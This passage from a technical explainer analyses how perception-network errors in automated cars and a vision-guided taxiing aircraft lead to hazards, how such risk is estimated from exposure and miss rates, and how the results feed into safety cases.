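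It uses patterns at two levels. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes the vehicle's behaviour, for example "braking stops for at least two seconds in total during the approach". A hazardous error pattern describes a component's errors, for example "the network misses the obstacle in at least 19 images".

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two properties. Applied to the example car, this gives:

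| | Changes the camera image | Does not change the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Affects whether a lack of braking causes harm | A person in the car's path | The grip of the tyres |
| Does not affect this | The colour of the person's coat | The weight of the person's keys |

Engineers need only the top row to determine how much lost braking is dangerous. To find out how the network could cause that loss, they add the coat and other conditions that change the image. They can ignore the keys. Some everyday descriptions cover more than one cell. A wet road, for instance, both reduces the tyres' grip and reflects headlights into the camera.

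The accompanying method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour:

1. Use a model of the vehicle to find the interruptions in braking that lead to a crash.
2. Find the inputs to the planner that produce those interruptions.
3. Find the inputs to the tracker, which follows objects from image to image, that produce those planner inputs.
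4. Measure how often the network produces the resulting sequences.

Steps 2 and 3 look for the weakest precondition, a term from program verification for the complete set of inputs that lead to a given output. The set has to be complete because any sequence left out could also lead to a crash. The backward reasoning stops at the network, whose error rate has to be measured in tests.

### A stationary car ahead

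In the MoSAFE demonstration of automated speed control, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. The planned braking is gentle, at 1 m/s², and stops the car 5 m short of the vehicle. If the car falls behind this plan, it can brake harder, at up to 8 m/s².

They then interrupted the braking in the model. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² as if the road were clear, unless it is already at full speed. The table shows the shortest total interruption that can produce each impact speed, with its ISO 26262 severity class.

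| Severity | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

The severity classes are deliberately pessimistic. They are based on the car's speed changing by the full impact speed during the collision, but in a collision with a vehicle of equal weight the change is only about half as large.

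The timing of the interruption matters as much as its length. Early in the approach, the car has plenty of room to make up for lost braking. A short calculation shows that the worst interruption begins when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 m from the stationary vehicle. If the car then accelerates for 1.97 seconds, it can no longer stop in time.

A single interruption at the worst moment is also more severe than several that add up to the same length. In one simulated approach, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, as did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Engineers can therefore use the total length of all interruptions to set an upper limit on the severity, without examining every possible sequence.

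The planner, the next component back, brakes only when it receives an obstacle, so braking is interrupted at every time step in which the tracker reports a clear road. The longest approach has 150 time steps, at ten per second, and a crash requires at least 19 of them to have a clear-road report. A crash in the most severe class requires at least 36.

The tracker reports a clear road only after the network has missed the vehicle in a set number of consecutive images. It can correct some of the network's misses but never adds any, so a dangerous sequence must also contain at least 19 misses by the network. Many sequences with more than 19 misses are harmless. For example, if the network missed the vehicle in every other image, 75 times in total, the tracker would correct every miss. The rule "fewer than 19 misses in 150 images" is therefore stricter than necessary but easy to check. It relies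 on the car measuring distance and its own speed correctly and reacting without delay.

Errors that seem more serious than a two-second gap in detection can be harmless in the same scenario. If the car always applies 14% less braking than it needs, it gets closer than planned, recalculates and brakes harder, and stops less than 2.5 cm past the intended point. Even with 50% too little braking, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which is within the 5 m margin. The planner can correct for weak braking because the car still detects the vehicle ahead. If the car also has gaps in detection, engineers need to recalculate the limit on misses, because weaker braking leaves less room to recover from a gap.

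### Different cars, different limits

Salay and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which an automated car approaches a stopped car, and found a much shorter limit. Their automated car uses a LiDAR network and travels at up to 40 km/h. It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s², so it can brake only a little harder than usual.

The worst interruption begins 19.65 m from the stopped car and lasts only 0.48 seconds. The approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s by then. It speeds up to 9.4 m/s during the interruption and then needs about 15.4 m to stop, which is almost all the distance that remains. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the researchers add nine frames to the five and get a limit of 14.

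Their pattern includes any approach with at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in up to 55 frames. Like the rule of 19, it includes harmless cases. For instance, two separate runs of nine misses contain 18 misses but are not dangerous, because the tracker compensates.

MoSAFE's developers also checked their calculation against a complete automated-driving system in a detailed simulator. After adjusting the model to this system, they predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, including nine bridged by the tracker. They then made the object detector appear to miss the stationary vehicle at the worst moment and ran 100 simulations for each number of misses. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with 23 misses, 17% of those with 24, and all of those with 27.

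The model was therefore conservative by about seven images, mainly because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can during an interruption, which the simulated car did not do. An error in this direction is acceptable in a safety analysis. However, even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3%. The tests also used only consecutive misses. The simplified model implies that intermittent misses are no worse, but the simulation did not check this.

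In a departure from ISO 21448, the developers also argue that engineers do not always need to identify triggering conditions to show that a system is safe. A miss may depend on image noise or on a background that nobody can describe. Engineers could instead divide the ODD by vehicle type, weather and road, and measure how often the dangerous sequences occur in each part.

This is a reasonable way to judge a finished network, because a crash is equally serious whether or not anyone can explain the miss. It is less helpful for improving the network, because the fix depends on the cause. It could also hide a rare trigger, such as a kneeling person, in the average for a category.

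### Aircraft on a runway

A study of aircraft taxiing shows how differently a network's accuracy and the safety of the whole system can look. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated a Cessna 208B that follows the centreline of a runway at 5 m/s. From the image of a camera on the right wing, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a turning rate:

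u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

On one of the runways, the system fails if the aircraft gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

The formula shows why the size of a prediction error is a poor measure of danger. Distances and angles to the right are positive. If the network overestimates p by 2.2 m and underestimates θ by 3.7 degrees, the errors cancel and the aircraft steers correctly. The direction of an error also matters. Suppose the aircraft is 8 m to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Estimates of 18 m and −2 m are both wrong by 10 m, but the first makes the aircraft turn left, back towards the centre, and the second makes it turn right, towards the edge.

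An accurate estimate does not guarantee safety either. An aircraft 9.8 m from the centreline and pointing 30 degrees outwards moves sideways at 2.5 m/s, so it crosses the limit in 0.08 seconds. It cannot turn back in that time even if the network's estimate is exactly right. If engineers label images by prediction error, they will count the image taken from this position as safe.

Chakraborty and colleagues label images by what happens to the aircraft afterwards. They calculate a backward reachable tube, the set of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft, under the network's control, eventually leaves the runway. They label images taken from positions and headings in this set as failures, regardless of the network's error. Because the set changes with the light, they train a second neural network to approximate it for morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast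 skies.

They used the labelled images to train a detector that warns of an approaching failure and hands over to a fallback controller. In simulation, this approach identified and handled system failures better than methods based on prediction error or the network's uncertainty. The result supports judging errors by their consequences, but the task was simple, with only three numbers describing the aircraft's state, a constant speed and no other traffic. A neural network also approximates the reachable tube, so the tube itself can contain errors.

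Aircraft engineers can use a fault tree to derive a requirement for the network from a failure of the whole aircraft. Suppose they classify leaving the runway at taxi speed as a "major" failure condition, for which the usual limit on large aeroplanes is one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. They allocate half of this limit to the vision system and the rest to the brakes, steering and other causes. The vision system causes a failure only if the network steers the aircraft towards the edge and a separate monitor does not stop it.

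If the monitor fails in one such case in 100, the network may produce at most one dangerous sequence in 2,000 hours. This assumes that the 1% failure rate holds in the conditions that mislead the network. If low sun affects both the network and the monitor, and the monitor fails in half of these cases, the network's limit becomes one dangerous sequence in 100,000 hours. The requirement limits sequences that would take the aircraft off the runway. An average error in metres could not replace it, because the average would include errors that cancel out and ignore whether the aircraft was already heading off the runway.

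### Changing planners and end-to-end networks

All these limits depend on the software that receives the network's output. If an update made the tracker in Salay and colleagues' car drop objects after four misses instead of nine, the limit would fall from 14 misses to nine, even though the network had not changed. If a company updates its planner every few weeks, its analysis could go out of date just as often.

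Much of the work can be reused after such an update, however, because the scenario and the calculation method stay the same. Engineers can recalculate the limit with the new values. In the MoSAFE study, the 500 simulation runs used to check the limit took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Retraining the network requires even less rework, because the dangerous sequences stay the same and engineers only have to remeasure how often they occur.

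Engineers can also set the limit in advance. The planning team would have to show that every new version of its software tolerates 13 misses during an approach, and the perception team would have to keep longer sequences of misses sufficiently rare. Each team could then change its own software without repeating the other's analysis.

This works best if the planner follows rules that engineers can model. If the planner is a neural network, they can still feed it sequences of misses in a simulator and see which cause crashes, but they cannot be sure they have found every such sequence.

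End-to-end driving networks pose a more fundamental problem because they turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. They don't produce a list of detected pedestrians to compare with the ground truth, so engineers cannot count misperceptions.

They can still analyse the vehicle's behaviour. In the speed-control example, losing 1.97 seconds of braking at the worst moment causes a collision whether the cause is a missed object or a bad decision. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition of failure also applies, because it requires only images, control commands and a set of states to avoid. Their framework explicitly allows the controller to be a single end-to-end network.

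With this approach, engineers can no longer rely on recorded images alone, because what the camera sees next depends on what the car has just done. They need a simulator that produces realistic images in response to the network's commands, and the results are only as good as those images. The calculation also becomes much harder on a street. Three numbers describe the taxiing aircraft, but a street scene also needs a position and a speed for every other car and pedestrian.

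The cause of a failure is also harder to find. If an end-to-end network does not brake for the man in the dark coat, the engineers do not know whether it failed to distinguish him from the road or could distinguish him but responded wrongly.

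## Estimating the risk under each condition

Engineers who know which sequences of misses are dangerous also need to estimate how often the car will produce them. This depends on how often the car meets each condition as well as how often the network fails in it, so a mild weakness in an everyday condition can add more to the total risk than frequent failures in a rare one.

### A total from exposure and error rates

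For the example car, a dangerous miss is an encounter in which the network misses a pedestrian for so long that only the driver can prevent a collision. The total rate R of dangerous misses is a sum over all conditions c:

R = Σ_c e_c · r_c

Here e_c is the exposure, the share of pedestrian encounters that take place under condition c, and r_c is the rate of dangerous misses in those encounters. The figures in the table are illustrative.

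| Condition | Share of encounters | Rate of dangerous misses | Dangerous misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 |
| Rain at night | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| Low sun | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100% | About 1.5 in 10,000 | 149.5 |

Low sun accounts for two thirds of the dangerous misses, although it affects only one encounter in a hundred. Halving the miss rate in low sun would cut the total by a third, whereas eliminating every dangerous miss in ordinary conditions would cut it by only 6%.

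The average rate in a test set equals this total only if the test set has the same mix of conditions as the road. With equal numbers of encounters under each condition, the average would be about 3.7 in 1,000, or 25 times too high. With no low sun in the test set, it would be about 5 in 100,000, a third of the true figure. Engineers should therefore measure the rate under each condition separately, then weight each rate by the exposure to that condition.

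A pooled average can also hide how little engineers know about a condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a YOLO detector on images from BDD100K. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the validation images. It found 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people are less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affect the average.

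Their measure of uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) for n observations, which gives 0.00008 for all the people together and 0.083 for the 22 in the foggy group. When they kept the situations separate and combined them only at the end, the overall uncertainty was 21 times the pooled value. Even this higher value may be too low, because they treated each person as an independent trial, and several of the 22 may appear in the same image. The study also counted misses in single images, and most of those misses would not be dangerous.

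### The decomposition of Salay and colleagues

Salay and colleagues apply the same idea to crashes in their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). For each hazardous misperception pattern, a driving scenario paired with the error sequences that would cause a crash in it, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, misperceptions) · P(misperceptions | scenario) · P(scenario)

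These are the crash rate, the misperception rate and the scenario rate. The misperception rate is itself a weighted sum over conditions j that affect perception but not the car's movement:

P(misperceptions | scenario) = Σ_j P(misperceptions | scenario, j) · P(j | scenario)

The conditions must not overlap, and one of them covers every situation the others leave out. The network's total risk is the sum of the risks from all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers.

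Their case study is the LiDAR car that approaches a stopped car and can tolerate at most 13 misses in 55 frames. They separated crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 m, from all others. The miss rates come from frames that show a car ahead in KITTI, a set of recordings from a German city.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
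| Upper limit of the 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at the upper limit | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 in 100,000 | 8.86 in 100,000 |

The misperception rate is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assumed that every such sequence ends in a crash, so the crash rate is 1. For the scenario rate, they assumed intersections 500 m apart with a stopped car at each one. The car covers 1.11 m per frame at its top speed, so 0.22% of frames end such an approach. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

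That number is small because it is a probability per frame, and a frame lasts a tenth of a second. It corresponds to about one crash every 5,000 km, which would be unacceptable. The number is an upper limit, so the true crash rate may be lower, but the evidence cannot rule out a rate that high.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although the network missed fewer cars in them. This is because the sample of crowded scenes is small, which makes the upper limit much higher than the measured rate. With the measured rates, the same formula gives about 6 dangerous sequences in 10 million approaches, and crowded scenes account for less than 1% of them. The 89% is therefore a reason to collect more crowded scenes, but it isn't evidence that crowds are dangerous.

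The upper limit for crowded scenes is also too low. Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is unreliable here because the 4.5% miss rate comes from only three misses in 67 frames. The exact binomial limit is about 15%, not 11%. The total then rises to about 1 in 640 approaches, 16 times the published figure.

The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the network may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, such cars would add one dangerous sequence per 1,000 approaches, ten times the total Salay and colleagues estimate for all cars.

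### Where exposure figures come from

For perception conditions, Salay and colleagues suggest weather records and, for the colours and shapes of vehicles, sales statistics. These sources are cheap and cover long periods, but they rarely measure the quantity engineers need. A weather record gives the share of hours with rain, while calculating the example car's total requires the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in rain. If it rains 8% of the time and half as many people walk when it does, about 4% of encounters happen in rain. Low sun can account for a larger share of encounters than of hours if many children walk to school just after sunrise.

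Recordings of real traffic can show directly how often dangerous situations occur. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) analysed vehicles travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in drone videos of German motorways. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could collide within five seconds under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. The average interval between hazards was about 18 seconds.

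They entered this figure into a model of an automated car. At their exposure rate, the car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving. If it overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks 150 in that time. Assuming that about one overlooked hazard in 10,000 leads to an accident, the chance of an accident is almost 2%. The researchers had no suitable data for this last probability, and a value ten times as high would raise the result to about 15%, so the estimate is uncertain even with good exposure data.

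Exposure also depends on the car. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that an automated car whose software prefers motorways will be behind trucks more often. Exposure figures from human drivers may therefore not apply to it. In the example car, the driver chooses the route, so exposure varies between drivers. Someone who commutes east every morning and west every evening meets the low sun far more often than average, so a fleet average understates the risk to people who walk along that road.

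Many triggering conditions have no ready-made statistics. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that engineers first have to define the unit, the boundary values and the measurement method for each one. For low sun, they would have to decide how many degrees above the horizon count as low and how far to the side the sun can be. They must use the same definition when they measure the miss rate, or the statistics and the miss rate will describe different conditions.

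### Overlapping and correlated conditions

The sum counts some misses twice if the conditions overlap. Suppose that, per million encounters, the example car has 25 dangerous misses in low sun on dry roads, 75 in low sun on wet roads, and 45 on wet roads without low sun, for a total of 145. An engineer who lists "low sun" and "wet road" as separate conditions would add 100 and 120 and get 220.

This error is on the safe side. Putze and colleagues use such a sum as an upper limit on the probability of harm:

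P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B is the hazardous behaviour, E is the hazardous event, in which the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, and H is the harm. The sum covers every known combination of T, B and E. The limit holds even if the combinations overlap, but only if the harm never arises in any other way. It was proposed partly because an example in the annex of ISO 21448 considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm.

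If the limit is too high to be useful, engineers can divide the conditions into non-overlapping groups, such as low sun on dry roads and low sun on wet roads. Each group then needs its own exposure figure and test data.

Multiplying exposure figures can understate the risk when conditions are correlated, as in the example of the turned head and the shadow. The general CUBICS method multiplies the shares of weather, light and other conditions, so it can make this error. Suppose 7% of all encounters take place at dawn or dusk, but half of those in fog do. The method then understates the share of encounters that take place in fog at dawn or dusk by a factor of about seven. Its users should count combinations directly where they have the data.

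A condition can also correlate with the driving scenario. Salay and colleagues give the example of slippery roads, where rain is more likely than on roads in general. The risk estimate for the example car must therefore combine the miss rate in rain with the number of misses the car can tolerate on a wet road.

### Encounters without a miss

Engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous misses in low sun is below 1 in 100 if the network completes 299 independent low-sun encounters without one. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the probability of completing n encounters without a dangerous miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 5% for n = 299. A network with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass.

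For any rate p and accepted error probability δ, the number of encounters is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n is roughly 3/p. The table applies this to the rates in the first example. The last column shows how many encounters engineers would have to record if they drove around and waited for each condition to occur.

| Condition | Rate to support | Independent encounters without a dangerous miss | Encounters to record in all |
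|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 315,000 |
| Rain at night | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 75,000 |
| Low sun | 1 in 100 | 299 | About 30,000 |

Engineers can collect low-sun encounters much faster by driving towards the sun at the right time of day. This does not distort the total risk estimate as long as they weight the result by the exposure to low sun in ordinary driving.

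Ordinary conditions need by far the most testing, although they contribute least to the total risk. If the engineers settled for showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 in those conditions, they would need only a tenth as many encounters, but the total risk they could claim would rise from about 1.5 to 2.4 in 10,000.

The numbers in the table are minimums, and a network that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the test. Even a network with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one dangerous miss in 299 low-sun encounters. Engineers can allow for one miss by planning a longer test of 473 encounters, but they cannot begin with 299 and add more after a miss. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending a failed test raises the chance that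 an unsafe system passes.

Confidence also falls when engineers combine results. If they make three claims at 95% confidence each, they can guarantee only 85% confidence in all three together. To keep 95% overall, they need about 98.3% for each claim, which raises the required number of low-sun encounters from 299 to 408.

### Why video frames are not independent

All these numbers refer to independent encounters. At ten images a second, the example car's camera records 300 images in half a minute, but these are not 300 independent encounters, so they can't establish a miss rate below 1 in 100.

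As with the man in the dark coat, the network tends to get images of the same encounter right or wrong together. Suppose n images come from encounters with m images each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same encounter. For estimating an average, the images are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 300 images from ten encounters and a correlation of 0.9, n_eff is about 11. Ten independent encounters without a miss support only a miss rate below 26%. An engineer who counted the images would claim a rate below 1%.

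Popov and colleagues found this kind of persistence when they ran PointPillars, the LiDAR network that Salay and colleagues also used, on recorded drives. They estimated that a missed object stays undetected for between a few and about 50 frames.

Different encounters can also be statistically dependent. For example, ten people who cross at the same traffic light within a minute all stand in the same glare. It is safer to count whole recorded drives, or at least drives on different days and roads, as the independent units.

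Dividing images at random between adjusting the system and testing it also causes leakage, because nearly identical images end up in both parts.

### A threshold chosen under one condition and used under another

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how much the choice of unit matters. They examined whether a detector of cars in LiDAR data that meets an error limit under one condition also meets it under another. The limit applies to false detections, which could cause ghost braking, and not to missed cars.

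The detector combines four PointPillars networks and outputs a box only if at least three of them find a car in roughly the same place. It calculates two uncertainty scores for each box. One rises when the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there. The system rejects a box if the score exceeds a threshold. The share of accepted boxes that are wrong, averaged over all frames, must stay below a set limit.

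The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold on recordings of one condition, such as clear weather, with a method called Learn then Test. It keeps the share of wrong boxes within the limit with 95% probability, provided that the recorded units are independent and future data resemble them.
2. Apply the same threshold to recordings of another condition, such as rain, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes.
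3. Compare the interval with the limit. If the whole interval is below the limit, the target holds in the new condition. If the whole interval is above it, the target does not hold. Otherwise the test is undecided.

Patel and Jung tested changes between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. Before calculating any results, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data. They first treated each frame as an independent unit, then each recorded sequence.

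| | Counted in frames | Counted in sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a clear result | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Clear results at the 1% limit | Yes, in both directions | None |
| Cases in which the target clearly did not hold | Yes | None |

Counted in frames, the 1% target clearly failed in all five divisions only when a threshold chosen on nuScenes was applied to KITTI. After some changes of distance, it failed in one or three divisions. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen for near objects failed for far ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Both failures occurred in at least four divisions for at least one of the scores. The target held every time when thresholds chosen for far objects were applied to near ones, or thresholds chosen in rain were applied in clear weather.

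If each sequence counts as one independent unit, almost none of these results hold. Choosing a threshold for the 1% limit takes at least 299 independent units. Testing it takes at least another 368, which is more because the test uses a stricter error probability of 2.5%. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 sequences and KITTI's contain 45, and neither number is enough to show that any of the three target limits was met. KITTI's sequences were too few even for a 10% limit, as were the 24 rainy sequences in nuScenes. Showing that the 1% limit is met in rain would take at least 667 rainy sequences, about 28 times as many.

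The absence of clear failures in the second count is not reassuring, because nearly all the tests were undecided. The first count suggests that thresholds often do not carry over, but its stated error probability does not hold because the frames are not independent. Patel and Jung partly checked the effect of this dependence by keeping each sequence entirely in one part of the data, while still counting frames. The transfers that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. This makes it less likely that the failures came from how they divided the data, although it does not make the frames independent.

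The thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system discarded most of the real cars it had found. Thresholds chosen in the same condition accepted only slightly more, with a median of at most 33%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the strict limit and the quality of these detectors, not from the transfer.

A system can meet the limit by rejecting nearly every box, because a frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong ones. If it accepts boxes in only one frame out of 200, the average share of wrong boxes cannot exceed 0.5%, even if every accepted box is wrong. In the example car, a threshold like this would almost eliminate ghost braking, but the car would miss most pedestrians. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

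They also found that a common quality measure, the area under the ROC curve, may not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a wrong detection receives a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. It rose slightly, from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain, but the average share of wrong detections at one threshold rose from 9% to 17%. The scores separated correct detections from wrong ones as well in rain as in clear weather, but more of the detections were wrong, and they were spread differently over the frames.

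The measured percentages apply only to these detectors. Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual time, and before any rejection the combined detector matched only 40% of the labelled cars. The rainy sequences also came from different places with different traffic, so the experiment does not show that rain caused the change. The minimum numbers of sequences do not depend on the detector, because they follow from the formula.

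Testing each condition separately can also remove the need for exposure figures. A detector that meets the limit in every condition meets it for any mix of them, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest rate that goes into it. This works only if the conditions do not overlap and the recordings of each are typical of it. It also requires a lot of data. To show a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 in low sun, the example car's engineers would need about 20,000 low-sun encounters without a dangerous miss.

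### Very rare harms

Fatal accidents are too rare for test driving to measure their rate directly. Human drivers cover hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents, according to the British statistics that Popov and colleagues cite. To show at 95% confidence that an automated car has fewer than one fatal accident per 300 million km, a company would have to drive about 900 million km without one. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would take 20 years to cover that distance, and a major software update could require starting again. Putze and colleagues call this approach infeasible for automated driving.

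The alternative is to split the rare event into more frequent ones and measure those. Betschinske and colleagues describe this for ghost braking, whose rate is the rate at which the system falsely predicts a collision multiplied by the probability that a false prediction makes the car brake. If engineers know each factor with 97.5% confidence, they know the product with at least 95% confidence.

Splitting the event into two parts does not by itself reduce the driving needed. Suppose the limit of one ghost braking in 5 million km is split into two limits, one false prediction in 10,000 km and one braking in 500 false predictions. Testing the original limit directly takes about 15 million km without ghost braking. Showing that the second limit is met takes at least 1,843 false predictions without braking, and at one false prediction in 10,000 km, collecting them would take about 18 million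 km.

Recordings from earlier cars reduce the test driving needed, because they may already contain thousands of false predictions. Engineers then need to drive the new car perhaps a few hundred thousand kilometres to measure the first factor. But they must show that false predictions in the old recordings resemble those of the new system, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do this. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing test driving and found that none could fully replace it.

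Multiplying factors can also give a wrong estimate when one condition affects several of them, as when low sun affects both the taxiing aircraft's network and its monitor. In the first example, if the driver fails to brake in one of 100 dangerous misses, there are 1.5 collisions per million encounters. If low sun also dazzles the driver, who then fails to brake in one of five dangerous misses in low sun, there are about 20 collisions per million encounters, 14 times as many.

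The total also leaves out triggers that nobody has recorded. For example, a posture that the network never detects would add nearly seven times the calculated total if it occurred in one encounter in 1,000.

For very rare harms, a calculated rate such as one in 100 million is not very trustworthy as an absolute number, because a single wrong assumption can change it tenfold. The calculation is much better for identifying which condition contributes most to the risk and where more data would reduce the uncertainty. It can also give good grounds for rejecting a network. For example, 20 dangerous misses in 300 independent low-sun encounters show that the rate of dangerous misses in low sun is well above 1 in 100, however often low sun occurs.

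## Building the safety case from the analysed failures

Engineers need a safety case to show that a car is safe enough, because test results and risk figures do not show this by themselves. The safety case connects them to that conclusion in a way that other people can check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in low sun". Evidence is a trusted fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

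Low sun is a useful example because it accounted for 100 of the 149.5 dangerous misses per million encounters in the illustrative calculation for the example car.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car brakes for pedestrians in low sun |
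| Strategy | The way engineers divide a claim into smaller ones | Treat each triggering condition separately |
| Solution | Evidence | Results of tests in low sun |
| Context | Definitions and operating conditions | The car's ODD |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true | The brakes work as designed |

Every branch should end in evidence. If one does not, engineers mark its last goal as undeveloped so that readers can find the gap quickly. The notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*), so a neat diagram can still contain a bad argument.

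### An argument for low sun

Suppose the engineers respond to the failures in low sun by adding a radar that can start braking by itself. Their main claim is that the remaining risk of not braking for a pedestrian in low sun is acceptable. As context, they define low sun as the sun being ahead of the car and less than 12 degrees above the horizon. They divide the claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
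|---|---|---|
| 1. Low sun makes the network miss pedestrians | Matched tests in a simulator and on a track, in which only the sun's position changes | The simulator reproduces glare in the lens and windscreen |
| 2. The network has at most one dangerous miss in 100 low-sun encounters | 368 independent encounters without one | The encounters resemble ordinary driving in low sun |
| 3. When the network dangerously misses someone in low sun, the radar fails to start the braking at most once in 20 cases | 72 independent track tests without a failure, all in situations that the network could not handle | The test dummy reflects radar as a person does |
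| 4. The remaining risk is acceptable | The calculated total is below a target that the company set in advance | Low sun affects 1% of encounters |

Multiplying the limits in claims 2 and 3 gives at most one failure in 2,000 low-sun encounters, or 5 per million encounters of all kinds, down from 100. This lowers the total for all conditions from 149.5 to 54.5 per million, below the company's target of 60. Each of the two tests supports its limit with 97.5% confidence, so both limits hold with at least 95% confidence.

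A critic could object to claim 1 that low sun is only one source of glare. A wet road or a glass façade can reflect light into the camera when the sun is high. The engineers could respond by defining the condition in terms of its effect on the camera, for example the share of saturated pixels around the pedestrian. They would then have to measure how often that much glare occurs, because statistics on the sun's position would no longer be enough.

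Claim 2 is vulnerable if all 368 encounters took place in one town in spring and involved upright adults. More tests of the same kind would not help. The engineers need to test in other places and seasons and with other people, or narrow the claim to what they tested. If they narrow it, they need a separate goal for the remaining low-sun encounters, which stays undeveloped until they have evidence for it.

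The weak point of claim 3 is that the camera and the radar may fail together, for instance when a parked van partly hides the pedestrian. Suppose the radar detects 99% of all pedestrians but only 80% of those the network misses. An engineer who used the 99% figure would calculate one failure per million encounters in low sun. The true number would be 20, which would bring the total to 69.5, above the target. The 72 tests therefore include only situations in which the network fails.

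Claim 4 raises the question of why 60 per million should be acceptable. ISO 21448 leaves the number to the developer but requires a rationale, and Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that can supply one:

- The new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces.
- Its benefits outweigh any new risks.
- The developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. As Hodge and colleagues explain, this means until a further reduction would cost far more than the safety benefit.
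- The system adds very little to people's natural risk of death.

The argument from the first principle is harder than it seems, because drivers who trust automatic braking may watch the road less than drivers who have to prevent every collision themselves. The engineers can avoid relying on the driver by counting all 54.5 dangerous misses as collisions and asking whether that number is acceptable. They need a separate argument about ghost braking, because the radar may detect people who are not there.

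### Linking the crash rate to the test results

Salay and colleagues illustrate a common gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template. The vehicle-level claim is that the cars have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the network-level claim is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how a change from 87% to 90% would affect the number of crashes.

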